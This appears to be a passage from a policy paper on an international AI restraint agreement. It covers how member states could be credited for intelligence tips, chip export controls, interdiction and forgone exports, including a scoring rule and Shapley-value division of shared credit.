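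Several governments may make the same claim because they all rely on one source, so their agreement isn't always confirmation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that members think there is a 10 percent chance that a site hides a cluster of chips, and that an intelligence service is four times as likely to report a cluster if there is one as if there isn't. One report raises the chance to 31 percent, and three independent reports raise it to 88 percent. If two of the three governments are only repeating the third, the chance stays at 31 percent, and crediting all three would reward two of them for adding no evidence.

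Crediting only the first state to report would be too harsh, because an independent second report is valuable. Members could instead require each state to declare whether it collected the information itself or received it from another government, and give no credit for passing it on. If states answered honestly, this would prevent double counting except where two intelligence services were unknowingly paying the same informant.

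### Sites where inspectors found nothing

The search for Iraq's weapons also gives a rough idea of how often leads from intelligence services produce anything. Hans Blix led UNMOVIC, the UN body that looked for chemical and biological weapons and missiles while the IAEA looked for nuclear ones. Penketh (2003), in *Blix*, reported that Blix was disappointed with the American and British intelligence. He told the BBC that inspectors had gone to "a great many sites" that the services named and had found something at only three. An IAEA article lists the finds as a stash of nuclear documents, some rocket boosters and several empty chemical warheads. In about 700 inspections altogether, Blix's teams found no weapons of mass destruction.

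Blix told Britain's official inquiry into the war that there were around three dozen sites, Arab News reported in 2010. That would mean a find at about one site in twelve. This ratio is rough because both numbers come from Blix, who gave them seven years apart, and they may not cover exactly the same visits. The IAEA's report to the Security Council supports one of the three finds, recording that a former scientist's home contained many documents on Iraq's old programme for enriching uranium with lasers.

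Iraq had no stocks of the weapons by then, so even a perfect intelligence service could not have led inspectors to any. At best, it could have warned them that the sites were probably empty.

Reports of "nothing found" deserve credit, but their value depends on how likely the search was to find a cluster if one existed. Suppose members think there is a 30 percent chance that a site hides a cluster. If an intelligence service that would find a real cluster nine times in ten reports nothing there, the chance falls to about 4 percent. If the service would find one only twice in ten, the chance falls only to about 26 percent. The two reports could be worded identically, and services don't publish their success rates.

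Inspectors on the ground can check suspicions raised by satellite images. Such images had drawn attention to buildings that Iraq had put up or rebuilt since 1998, and the IAEA visited them and found no sign of resumed nuclear activity. Even so, Blix recalled in remarks published by the Carnegie Endowment (2004) that in March 2003 UNMOVIC could not rule out that weapons remained. He concluded that there were none only at the end of May, after the occupation had begun.

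Members would have to limit which negative reports they credited, or a state could earn credit by reporting that thousands of barns contained no training runs. They could credit a negative report only if it concerned a site they had asked about.

### Scoring the tips

Suppose state A sends 100 tips in a year and inspectors confirm 5, while state B sends 6 and inspectors confirm 4. The table shows four ways of scoring these records.

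| Method | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tips | 100 | 6 |
| Number of confirmed tips | 5 | 4 |
| 10 points for each confirmed tip, minus 1 for each other tip | −45 | 38 |
| Stated probabilities, scored later | 0.16 | 2.59 |

State A ranks above State B by number of tips and by number confirmed, but it also causes 95 fruitless inspections, while B causes 2. If all of A's tips concerned one country, checking them could take five years under the MIRI draft's yearly limit on challenge inspections. Deducting a point for each unconfirmed tip accounts for the wasted inspections and reverses the ranking, because A gets 50 − 95 = −45 and B gets 40 − 2 = 38. A deduction would also discourage a state from naming a rival's lawful data centre just to disrupt it or get inspectors inside.

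But an unconfirmed tip may still be accurate. The Iraq Inquiry records that Britain gave UN inspectors leads on 19 sites, based on about 30 pieces of intelligence. The inspectors visited seven, partly examined an eighth and used ground-penetrating radar at a ninth. Under the deduction, Britain would have lost ten points, one for each site that nobody examined. The American and Chinese vetoes in the MIRI draft would make this worse, because whoever sent an accurate tip would lose points if a veto blocked the inspection.

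"Confirmed" is also ambiguous. On Blix's rough figures, 3 finds at 36 sites would score −3. If only weapons of mass destruction counted as confirmation, the score would be −36. The aluminium tubes would also be hard to score, because the purchase was real but the suspicion about it wasn't borne out.

The deduction may also discourage intelligence services from sharing useful tips. A tip with probability p of being confirmed earns 10p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. A service would therefore lose points on average by sharing a tip with a 5 percent chance of being confirmed. But twenty such tips would on average include one real site, and members might be willing to make twenty visits to find a covert training run.

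A smaller penalty helps, but someone has to choose its size. At 0.2 points, the break-even probability falls to about 2 percent, and A scores 31 against B's 39.6. At 0.1 points, A is ahead again, with 40.5 against B's 39.8. Members could instead leave a tip unscored until someone checks it. That is fairer to a state whose tips nobody followed up, but it lets states submit uncheckable rumours without penalty.

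A better method is to ask each state how likely its tip is to be right, and score the answer later. Let b be the probability members gave before the tip that the site holds a cluster, and q the probability the state gives. The result, x, is 1 if inspectors find a cluster and 0 if they establish that there isn't one. The state's credit is (x − b)² − (x − q)², which is positive when its estimate was closer to the result than the members' estimate. A state earns the most credit, on average, by giving its honest estimate. If that estimate is right, its average credit is (q − b)², which is never negative.

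In the table, b is 1 percent, A says 5 percent for every tip, and B says 67 percent. Each of A's confirmed tips adds 0.0776 to its score and each unconfirmed one subtracts 0.0024, so A finishes slightly above zero. If A had claimed 50 percent for all 100 tips, it would have scored about −20. A government in the position the CIA describes, passing on documents it doubted, could say 5 percent and risk almost nothing.

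The formula also covers negative reports. If members had put the chance of a covert training run at a site at 30 percent, and a state put it at 4 percent and there turned out to be no run, the state would earn 0.088, more than A earns for a confirmed tip.

Weak warnings still earn very little credit under this method. On average, one of B's tips earns about 270 times as much as one of A's, although it is only 13 times as likely to be right. Members could multiply the credit by the size of the suspected cluster, so that a weak warning about 100,000 chips earned more than a strong one about 20. They would also have to agree on b, and a state that expected to report on a site would want them to choose a very inaccurate value.

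A good score could also come from luck. A service whose tips were right only half the time would still get four or more out of six right about a third of the time, so one year of B's tips is weak evidence of its skill. Members would have to add up scores over several years and wait for the truth about sites that inspectors could not immediately confirm or rule out. A government that wants recognition before its next election would have little incentive to work for credit that arrives so late.

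### Secret work and public credit

Countries would do most of the spying even without an agreement, so members need to reward sharing. In Iraq, the IAEA repeatedly asked governments for information that inspectors could act on. Governments gave more towards the end, but the nature and extent of the information "remained limited". Credit might have persuaded them to share some of what they held back. But intelligence services also keep secrets for reasons that credit doesn't address, above all the fear of losing a source.

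Public credit can endanger a source. If inspectors uncover a hidden data centre in March and the technical body announces in April that a certain state has earned a large credit, the violator knows which state's spies to look for. Publishing only a broad grade every few years would help, although with few discoveries and few capable intelligence services, even a grade might reveal the source. Some contributors will prefer no recognition, and an agreement should let them decline it.

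A small trusted panel could judge the tips in private. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) proposes a similar panel to assess how well verification methods work. That panel, cleared or jointly trusted, would protect the methods and release its conclusions with their range of uncertainty. Daley warns that this cannot create shared assurance if the parties distrust the panel or how it safeguards their information.

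That distrust would be severe between the United States and China, since each would be supplying tips about the other. An American service would not explain its sources in China to a panel with a Chinese member, and China would not accept credits awarded by a panel without one. Scoring stated probabilities avoids part of this problem, because the panel would need only the location, the probability, the date and what inspectors later found, not how the service got its information. A state could lodge the first three in a sealed record before the inspection and open it afterward.

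However, even the number can give away a source. A service that reports 95 percent probably has somebody inside, so a cautious one might report 60 percent and accept less credit. The panel also couldn't tell whether two tips came from the same informant without asking about sources. In such cases the state could tell the panel more or go without the credit.

A panel might manage to award standing in this way, such as a stronger claim to a seat on the Council, but reducing a country's payments would be harder. The United States and China, the draft's two initial funders, also have some of the largest intelligence services. If tips reduced what each owed, China would be accepting a smaller American payment as a reward for spying on China, based on evidence it could not examine.

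## Interdicting chips and running export controls

Keeping chips from buyers outside an agreement is less secret than spying. Governments can count the licences they issue, the shipments they inspect and the smugglers they prosecute. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, with help from several allies. Members could draw on that experience, though only by analogy.

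### What the work involves

A government that controls exports lists the goods it worries about and requires a licence to sell them to certain buyers or places. Licensing officers have to look beyond the buyer's address and find out who the buyer is, who owns it and what it will do with the goods. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the US controls. Under its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the company itself is in another country.

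Customs officers compare shipments with their paperwork and open a few, usually acting on a lead. After delivery, officials can make an end-use check, a visit to confirm that the buyer is keeping and using the goods where and how it declared. A check abroad needs the host government's consent. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* describes a rule that lets the US government tighten controls on exports to companies whose own governments prevent these checks.

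Investigators then try to build cases. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, about how they do it. BIS draws on trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' reports of their own violations, and end-use checks. American firms design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories in other countries make them, so American police have little chance to stop a diverted shipment. A chip may also pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, so a prosecutor may need records from several countries. By the time there is enough evidence to seize the chips, they may be running in a country that will not hand them over.

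Most of these tasks would suit a tariff. The technical body could credit a day's work by a customs officer or an investigator much as it would an inspector's. Companies also do a good deal of the checking, since the law makes them vet their customers, and a government might want to claim their costs as its own contribution. It would be safer to leave those costs out, because they would be hard to audit and companies in every member state would have similar duties.

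### How many chips get through

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, with as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. Indictments and investigative journalism have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together give a minimum for the number of chips smuggled. Researchers at Epoch AI and at CNAS, an American policy institute, have built statistical models from these known cases to estimate the total.

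The estimates are very uncertain because they depend on how much smuggling goes undetected. Feldgoise says it matters a great deal whether that share is 50 percent or 90 percent. If the known schemes involved, hypothetically, 50,000 chips, the total would be 100,000 at 50 percent and 500,000 at 90 percent.

A restraint agreement would have less room for error than the current controls. Feldgoise describes the American aim as breaking up large smuggling rings, since preventing all smuggling is impossible. But if the smuggled chips were as fast as H100s, 1 percent of the estimated total, working together, could reach the MIRI draft's training limit in under three days.

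The case of Megaspeed International, a cloud-computing company in Singapore, shows how hard it is to get a reliable figure even when the authorities know where to look. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) reports that Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, which suppliers shipped without a licence because on paper it was a Singaporean company. American officials suspect that Megaspeed diverted chips to China, but the company denies wrongdoing (Stan, 2026, *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules*). Members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang of Nvidia in early December 2026, but the hearings did not establish how many chips had gone to Megaspeed or how many had ended up in China.

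Singapore and the United States are both investigating the company, and they disagree about how much each has helped the other. Singapore's home affairs ministry has complained that the US Department of Justice and the FBI gave its investigations little help despite repeated requests, according to Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*. Giving evidence to another country's prosecutors is an in-kind contribution that a count of seizures would miss. The technical body could log each request, when the other state answered and whether the answer was useful, so that other members could at least check a complaint like Singapore's.

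### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026, shortly after the Megaspeed affair became public, the United States issued a rule on chip exports that took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, which BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes as having a higher than normal risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. Chips going to companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

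The rule also covers companies that rent chips instead of buying them. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing over a network was not an export, so data centres abroad could serve Chinese customers who could not have bought the same chips, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing a "significant" amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure American rules use for chips. That is about 760 H100s, nearly 50 times the 16 that the MIRI draft would allow outside declared facilities.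 A restraint agreement that copied the rule would have to lower the threshold considerably.

BIS's summary of the rule lists several penalties for countries that "tolerate evasion", including import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status under American export controls, but no reward for preventing it. No number of prosecutions or end-use checks, and no level of leakage, would entitle a country on the list to have the licence requirement lifted. The exemption for American companies doesn't reward enforcement either, because it depends on where a company has its headquarters. If Singapore doubled its customs staff, a Singaporean data-centre operator would still need a licence, even though an American operator in Singapore would not.

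Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) adds that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for choosing these five and doesn't explain how officials will measure success. Politics may have affected the choice. Stan, citing the news outlet Semafor, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put off listing Singapore several times until criticism of the department mounted.

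Listed countries may still win relief informally, by negotiating or by submitting comments until 19 January 2027. Singapore is seeking what its digital minister, Josephine Teo, calls "trusted access" for legitimate businesses. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) quotes a statement in which the government denied condoning companies that use their links with Singapore to break other countries' laws. Malaysia opened an inquiry into alleged re-exports and planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects of the American requirements once it had officially received them (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). Its prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on other investors (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*,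 2026). Neither government can be sure that these efforts will change its position on the list.

Members of a restraint agreement could do better by publishing in advance the conditions for easier licensing. Faster access to chips for lawful use would reward even a state that owes no assessed contributions.

### Why seizures mislead

Any such conditions would need a measure of good enforcement. The number of chips a country seizes, though the obvious measure, can rank countries in the wrong order, as this invented example shows.

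| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that smugglers try to move | 1,000 | 100 |
| Chips seized | 300 | 50 |
| Chips that get through | 700 | 50 |
| Share seized | 30% | 50% |

If members gave credit for each chip seized, A would earn six times as much as B, although 14 times as many chips get past it. B earns less because it deters most smugglers from trying. Suppose B once faced 1,000 attempts and seized half of them. If its growing reputation then cut attempts to 100, its seizures would have fallen from 500 to 50. Its credit and the number of chips getting through would both have fallen by nine-tenths. A state credited this way would earn more if smugglers stayed confident enough to keep trying.

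However, B's enforcement may not be the only reason there is little smuggling through its ports. B might have little trade in electronics, or its smugglers might have moved to A.

Members could count checks instead. A state controls how many checks it makes, and it earns credit for honest effort even when there is nothing to find. But the value of the count depends on which buyers are checked, and officials who need to reach a quota will visit cooperative buyers close to the capital. The technical body could prevent this by choosing the buyers itself, partly at random, and crediting only those visits.

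Counting visits could also favour an expensive method over a cheaper one. Feldgoise and colleagues at CSET compared physical inspections with a technique that estimates a chip's location from the time a signal takes to travel between it and trusted servers. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the signal method did. The signal method has serious limitations, and inspectors would still be useful for following up suspicious results. But a tariff that credited only visits would reward states for inspecting sites where a signal would have been enough.

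The number of chips that get through, or leakage, is much closer to what members care about, but nobody observes it directly. State B's officers know only that they seized 50 chips. If they catch half of all smuggled chips, another 50 escaped, but if they catch a tenth, 450 did. Estimating leakage from known cases also gives states a reason not to investigate, because a state that investigates more thoroughly will uncover more smuggling and may look worse for it.

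With each government's consent, the technical body could estimate detection rates by sending disguised shipments of dummy chips through the country's ports and counting how many the officers stop. Suppose it sends 40 through each state, and A stops 12 while B stops 20. The true detection rate would probably be between 18 and 45 percent for A and between 35 and 65 percent for B. Combined with the seizures in the table, these rates imply that between about 360 and 1,360 chips escaped A, and between about 27 and 92 escaped B. These estimates of escaped chips are wide but do not overlap, so even a small trial would correctly rank the two states by how many chips escaped. The trial would probably overstate both states' detection rates, since professional smugglers know more about a port's weaknesses than the technical body does.

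Legal capacity, meaning the laws, powers and staff a state has for this work, is easier to verify. Other members can read the statute and ask how many prosecutors have been trained to use it. Capacity matters because a government can punish only what its own law forbids. Singapore's wider investigation, which involves Megaspeed, concerns possible false declarations about server purchases. Teo has said that Singapore will hold companies to account if they "also violate our laws", a narrower promise than enforcing American laws. A state that has not made re-exporting controlled chips an offence could have no power to stop a shipment, even one it knows about.

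A state can have a good law and not use it, so legal capacity makes more sense as a condition for receiving any credit than as a source of credit. Once a state met that condition, it could earn credit for checks the technical body had requested, at a higher rate if its officers were good at finding decoys. It could report its seizures as evidence for investigators, but would earn no credit for them.

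American officials have struggled to measure the results of a similar effort, the Proliferation Security Initiative. The United States launched this coalition in 2003 to intercept shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and related materials. More than 100 states have endorsed its principles, but it has no treaty or secretariat, and much of its visible activity consists of meetings and exercises. GAO reported in 2008 that American agencies lacked indicators for measuring results. In 2012 it found that the agencies had adopted common policies and procedures but still had no such measures, which made it hard to judge whether the activities were achieving their aims.

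In October 2003, German and Italian authorities stopped the *BBC China*, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. American officials presented this as a success for the Proliferation Security Initiative, but John Wolf, the former assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, later said that the operation was separate from it. Members of an AI restraint agreement would need to record at the time of each seizure whether it resulted from the agreement, since officials will be tempted to decide afterwards. Members could also hold interdiction exercises, and might give them some credit as training.

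### Whether to credit exports a state gives up

A government can show its spending on customs work in its budget, but the cost of a refused export licence falls mainly on industry. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that a bill before the US Congress would put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. Japan and South Korea have also limited what their firms sell to China. Any count of in-kind contributions needs a rule on whether to include the sales that these states forgo.

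Park (2026) argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the United States cannot substantially slow China's progress without the countries that make memory chips and chip-making equipment. The controls cost those countries unequal amounts. When Japan restricted equipment exports in 2023 at Washington's urging, some Japanese politicians and business leaders feared that Beijing would retaliate and that firms with many Chinese customers would suffer. In Park's view, Washington must acknowledge and offset such costs if it wants the cooperation to last. The same reasoning would apply to a restraint agreement, because a government whose largest exporter bears the cost of making everyone safer will be constantly tempted to approve doubtful licences.

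On the other hand, members would all promise not to supply chips or chip-making machines to certain buyers, so they would be obliged to refuse them. As with hosting inspectors, the best argument for payment is that the burden is so uneven. A country that makes no such machines gives up nothing by promising not to sell them.

If members do decide to give credit, they would have to estimate sales that never happened. The next table shows a hypothetical claim for $1 billion of lost orders.

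| Step | Remaining claim |
|---|---|
| Orders the company says it lost | $1,000 million |
| After subtracting $300 million of machines it sold to other buyers instead | $700 million |
| After subtracting $100 million of orders the buyers would have cancelled anyway | $600 million |
| After subtracting the $360 million it saved by not building the rest | $240 million |

These deductions reduce the claim by three-quarters, and each can be disputed. A company with a long waiting list loses little when it turns away one customer, because it can send the machine to the next. Deciding whether a buyer would have cancelled means guessing at the buyer's plans. The savings are real only if the factory can use its workers and materials for something else.

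The last year before controls may also be a poor baseline for measuring lost sales, because buyers who expect controls have good reason to stock up. Park notes that Japan's controls followed a surge in Chinese purchases of chip-making equipment. If members compared later sales with that year, they would count the surge as normal trade and credit the exporting state for losses that its company had partly recovered in advance. An average over several earlier years would be fairer.

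Buyers may also switch to a product that is still legal. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* recounts that the United States decided in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200. The following month, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials review license applications for certain chips. If a customer who wants the newest model buys H200s instead, Nvidia loses only the difference between the two sales.

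It is also unclear which country should receive the credit. ASML is Dutch, but two of its key suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German. If the Netherlands claimed the full price of a machine and Germany claimed the price of its optics and lasers, members would credit the German parts twice. They could avoid this by letting each country claim only for the work done there. But a claim would then need accounts from every supplier, including some that would rather not show a competitor's government what they charge.

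A further objection is that controls also benefit the state that imposes them, and Hildebrandt's measure tries to separate out this private benefit. According to the Elcano Royal Institute, Washington aims to keep China permanently behind while American companies use the revenue from older chips to pay for newer ones. If that is right, the American lost sales are not additional. The objection is weaker for the other suppliers. South Korean firms limited memory sales and upgrades to their Chinese plants after direct American pressure, so their government can more plausibly say that it would otherwise have allowed them. It would still be hard to put a percentage on this, because every exporter would describe itself as reluctant.

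Today's figures may be a poor guide because most of them concern sales to China. In the MIRI draft, China is a founding member, and members may own chips in declared facilities. Nvidia might therefore sell more chips to China than it can now, and instead lose sales to countries that stayed outside. ASML could lose machine sales even to members, because the Council's unanimity rule would let either the United States or China block a sale that the Netherlands was willing to make. The Dutch would then have a good argument for charging the loss to the Council.

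### The precedent of the embargo on Iraq

States have asked for compensation for lost trade before. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the UN Security Council banned almost all trade with Iraq, and every member state had to comply. Article 50 of the UN Charter gives any state that suffers special economic problems from such measures a right to consult the Council about a solution, but not a right to be paid. Twenty-one states, including Jordan, India, Bangladesh and Yugoslavia, invoked Article 50, and together they put their losses at more than $30 billion.

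These totals combined losses that came directly from the embargo, such as unsold exports, with losses from the invasion itself, such as the wages Asian workers stopped sending home when they fled Kuwait. The UN later set up a commission that compensated victims of the invasion out of Iraq's oil revenue, but it rejected claims for losses that resulted only from the embargo. Claimants therefore had to separate the effects of the invasion from those of the embargo, though the two began within a week of each other.

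Most of the help came instead from a group of donors led by the United States, which promised more than $10 billion, mainly to Egypt, Turkey and Jordan. Egypt and Turkey were not among the 21 states that had applied under Article 50. Both suffered serious losses, and Turkey had shut a pipeline that carried Iraqi oil across its territory, but both were also essential to the coalition against Iraq. The donors seem to have given more weight to a country's importance to the coalition than to its losses.

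That precedent is discouraging for a small exporter but fairly encouraging for the Netherlands. It also suggests that members should settle compensation before the controls begin. They could give each exporting state an allowance set in advance, based on several earlier years of sales and falling to zero over perhaps five years as its companies find other customers. The allowance would not accurately measure the state's losses, but companies could not increase it by exaggerating the orders they had lost, and nobody would have to estimate what they would have sold without the controls.

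### Controls that allies agree to and controls imposed on them

The United States is considering a way to secure allied export controls without offering credit for them. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would give the US government 150 days to assess whether allies had adopted restrictions comparable to its own on exporting and servicing chip-making equipment. If an ally fell short, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to that country's equipment, as Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) explains. The Council on Foreign Relations says the act would ban exports to China of all of ASML's deep ultraviolet immersion machines, the most sophisticated chip-making tools that China can still obtain.

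The act was not yet law in early December 2026. Its supporters had attached it to the annual defence bill, and the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said this made it much more likely to be adopted. The Dutch government was trying to get the act removed from the bill. On 30 November Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations still expected Congress to pass the act by the end of the year.

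The act judges allies by their restrictions, which is a test of legal capacity. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, responded with a claim about results, that European controls were effective and there was "no leakage". Restrictions don't determine results, since a country could match every American restriction and enforce none of them, or have looser rules and apply them strictly. Šefčovič's claim is also much harder to prove because any estimate of leakage is uncertain, although a few dozen bus-sized lithography machines are easier to track than half a million chips.

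If the act passes, it will also weaken any later Dutch claim for credit, because the Netherlands gives up nothing by refusing to license a sale that American law already blocks. Members of a restraint agreement would need to choose a baseline date, and the choice could be worth billions of dollars. The Dutch refusal would count as a contribution only if the baseline predates the act. There is therefore a practical reason for Šefčovič's principle that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", since a government that can lose credit through another country's legislation will be slow to volunteer controls of its own.

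Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on the supply chains behind AI, relies on agreement but places no binding duty on its signatories to control exports. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its declaration in December 2025, agreeing to strengthen critical supply chains and coordinate their economic-security efforts. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on expanding access to AI, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*. The Elcano Royal Institute calls the declaration a non-binding statement of intent that creates no new instruments, and notes that the controls the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea apply came from earlier arrangements.

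A state should therefore get no credit for enforcement for signing the declaration, though it might for a control that it adopted afterwards. Signing has not given Singapore, a founding signatory, much protection either, since eleven months later it was on the American list of countries with a high risk of diversion.

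## Dividing credit when results are joint

Stopping a single covert training run may take one state's intelligence, another's customs officers and a third's permission to inspect a site. Members could value each contribution separately, but those values may not add up to the value of the result. Suppose two intelligence services search independently for a hidden data centre, and each has a 50 percent chance of finding it. Their combined chance is 75 percent, not 100, because a quarter of the time both would find it, so adding their separate values overstates what they achieve. Adding understates the joint value when contributions depend on each other. A tip about a building can be worthless if nobody may enter it, and so can a right of entry if nobody knows where to go, but together they may expose a violation.

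### Sums, weakest links and best shots

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone provides. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) added two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the amount equals the smallest individual effort, as when each person maintains one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it equals the largest, as when several people try for one prize and one success is enough.

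Suppose states A, B and C contribute 2, 5 and 9 units of effort. The table shows how much the common good would grow if one of them added another unit.

| Rule | Common good now | One more unit from A | One more unit from B | One more unit from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 16 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Weakest link | 2 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Best shot | 9 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

The result of routinely inspecting declared data centres is roughly the sum of what each contributor does. If 500 sites each need a visit, every completed visit adds about the same amount until all 500 have had one, no matter who sends the inspectors. This is also why a fixed tariff works well for crediting inspectors' working days.

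Export controls on chip-making machines are closer to a weakest link, because a non-member needs only one willing seller. If A licenses sales freely, stricter licensing by B and C achieves very little. Ports are similar, although stricter ports still help a little because smugglers must go to some trouble to switch to another. In both cases, C might do more good by training A's officials than by hiring more of its own. C should then get the credit for the improvement, because crediting A would give states a reason to start out lax.

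Designing a secure device to monitor AI chips is a best-shot task. Once one state has a good design, the others can copy it, so the second-best design adds nothing. B would have to add five units of effort to raise the common good by one. A second search for a hidden data centre still has value, even though one accurate report may be enough, because nobody knows beforehand which service will succeed. With the two services above, the second search raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points.

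These differences affect how much states will do without credit. Hirshleifer showed that the usual shortfall in voluntary effort is smaller under the weakest-link rule and larger under the best-shot rule. A participant that does less when it is the weakest link reduces its own protection, whereas in a best-shot task it can wait for someone else to succeed. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this prediction with people who contributed in turn, and the results strongly confirmed it.

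Governments may behave differently from experimental subjects. A port state that earns a lot from re-exporting chips, or thinks the danger is exaggerated, may not mind being the weakest link. Still, the finding suggests that members should use most of their rewards for best-shot tasks, where every capable state is tempted to leave the work to another.

### The Shapley value

Many violations will require several kinds of contribution at once, and members will need a rule for dividing the credit. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed one in 1953. Imagine that the participants join the effort one at a time, and that each receives the value it adds on joining. That value depends on the order, so the rule takes the average over every possible order. Participant i's share is

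φᵢ = Σ [(|S| − 1)! × (n − |S|)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

The sum covers every group S that includes i. n is the number of participants, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the value of what S could achieve alone. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which the other members of S join first, i joins next, and everyone else joins after that.

In an invented case, members award 120 credits for stopping a violation. State I supplies intelligence, State H gives inspectors access, and State X enforces export controls. State I can stop the violation with help from either H or X, but H and X cannot stop it without State I. The three states can join the effort in six possible orders.

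| Order of joining | State that makes the group sufficient |
|---|---|
| I, H, X | H |
| I, X, H | X |
| H, I, X | I |
| H, X, I | I |
| X, I, H | I |
| X, H, I | I |

State I makes the difference in four of the six orders, so it receives 80 credits. H and X each make the difference in one order, so they receive 20 each. If stopping the violation takes all three states, the last to join always makes the difference. Each state comes last in two orders, so each receives 40.

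A more obvious rule is to credit each state with what the members would lose without it. When state I needs only one partner, this rule gives it all 120 credits and gives H and X nothing, because either could drop out without harm. But if both dropped out, I's intelligence would be useless. When all three states are necessary, losing any one would make the effort fail, so the rule credits each with 120, and the members owe 360 credits for a result worth 120. *The Shapley Value*, a set of lecture slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, uses the same difficulty to explain why Shapley's method is needed.

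The Shapley value can also divide credit when A, B and C make efforts of 2, 5 and 9. Under the sum rule, each state gets credit equal to its effort. Under the best-shot rule, all three share credit for the first 2 units, which any of them could have supplied. B and C share the next 3, and C alone gets the last 4, so the shares are about 0.67, 2.17 and 6.17. Under the weakest-link rule, if an absent state counts as making no effort, the three split the 2 units equally and get about 0.67 each. If A then raises its effort from 2 to 3, the common good grows by one unit but A's credit grows by only a third of a unit, so the Shapley value gives a weak incentive to the state whose improvement matters most.

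### Do the axioms suit enforcement?

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that no other method satisfies four conditions, or axioms. Young (1985), in *Cost Allocation*, sets them out for sharing costs, but they apply equally to credit:

- The shares add up to the value of the result.
- Two participants that add the same amount to every group receive the same share.
- A participant that adds nothing to any group receives nothing.
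- The shares for two separate results, added together, equal the shares for both results treated as one.

If credit reduces what states pay, it is hard to dispute that shares should add up to the value of the result, since the rule that awards 360 credits for a result worth 120 would leave the budget short. Equal treatment is less convincing because the calculation leaves out what each state gave up. H and X receive equal shares even if H let inspectors halt a data centre for three days and X only refused a licence.

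Denying credit to a participant that adds nothing to the result can be unfair. Suppose members ask a state to search its territory for hidden chips, and it searches thoroughly but finds none. If members calculate the shares afterwards, knowing that the chips were elsewhere, this state gets no credit, and few governments would volunteer for the next search. Members can avoid this by calculating the shares beforehand, based on each search's chance of success.

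The fourth axiom mostly makes bookkeeping easier. If I, H and X stop a second violation, this time with all three necessary, I gets a total of 120 credits and the others get 60 each, whether members score the two cases together or separately. But the axiom applies only when the results' combined value equals the sum of their separate values. If the first success deterred other violators, the second may be worth less, and members would have to value the two together.

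Young's defence of the Shapley value seems better. Among methods that divide the whole value and treat identical participants alike, it is the only one under which a participant never loses credit when its contribution to every group rises or stays the same, so no state could gain by becoming less useful.

However, some groups may feel they could do better alone. In the example, I and H could have stopped the violation by themselves, but they receive only 100 of the 120 credits between them. I and X have the same complaint. The only division that satisfies both pairs gives everything to I. The core is economists' term for the divisions that leave no group with such a complaint. Young proved that with five or more participants, no method can both choose a division from the core whenever one exists and guarantee that a state's credit never falls when a group it belongs to becomes more effective.

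Members of a restraint agreement should probably care more about the second of these. Towns that share a water system can leave and build their own, but members I and H could not take their 120 credits with them, because the credits have value only while the other members honour them.

### Who fills in the table?

Calculating a Shapley value requires knowing what every possible group could have achieved. The number of groups grows quickly, from seven with three states to more than a million with twenty. Young describes a study of a joint water supply for 18 municipalities in the Skåne region of Sweden, which had 262,143 possible groups. Nobody could estimate the cost of a system for each group, so the analysts merged the municipalities into six units.

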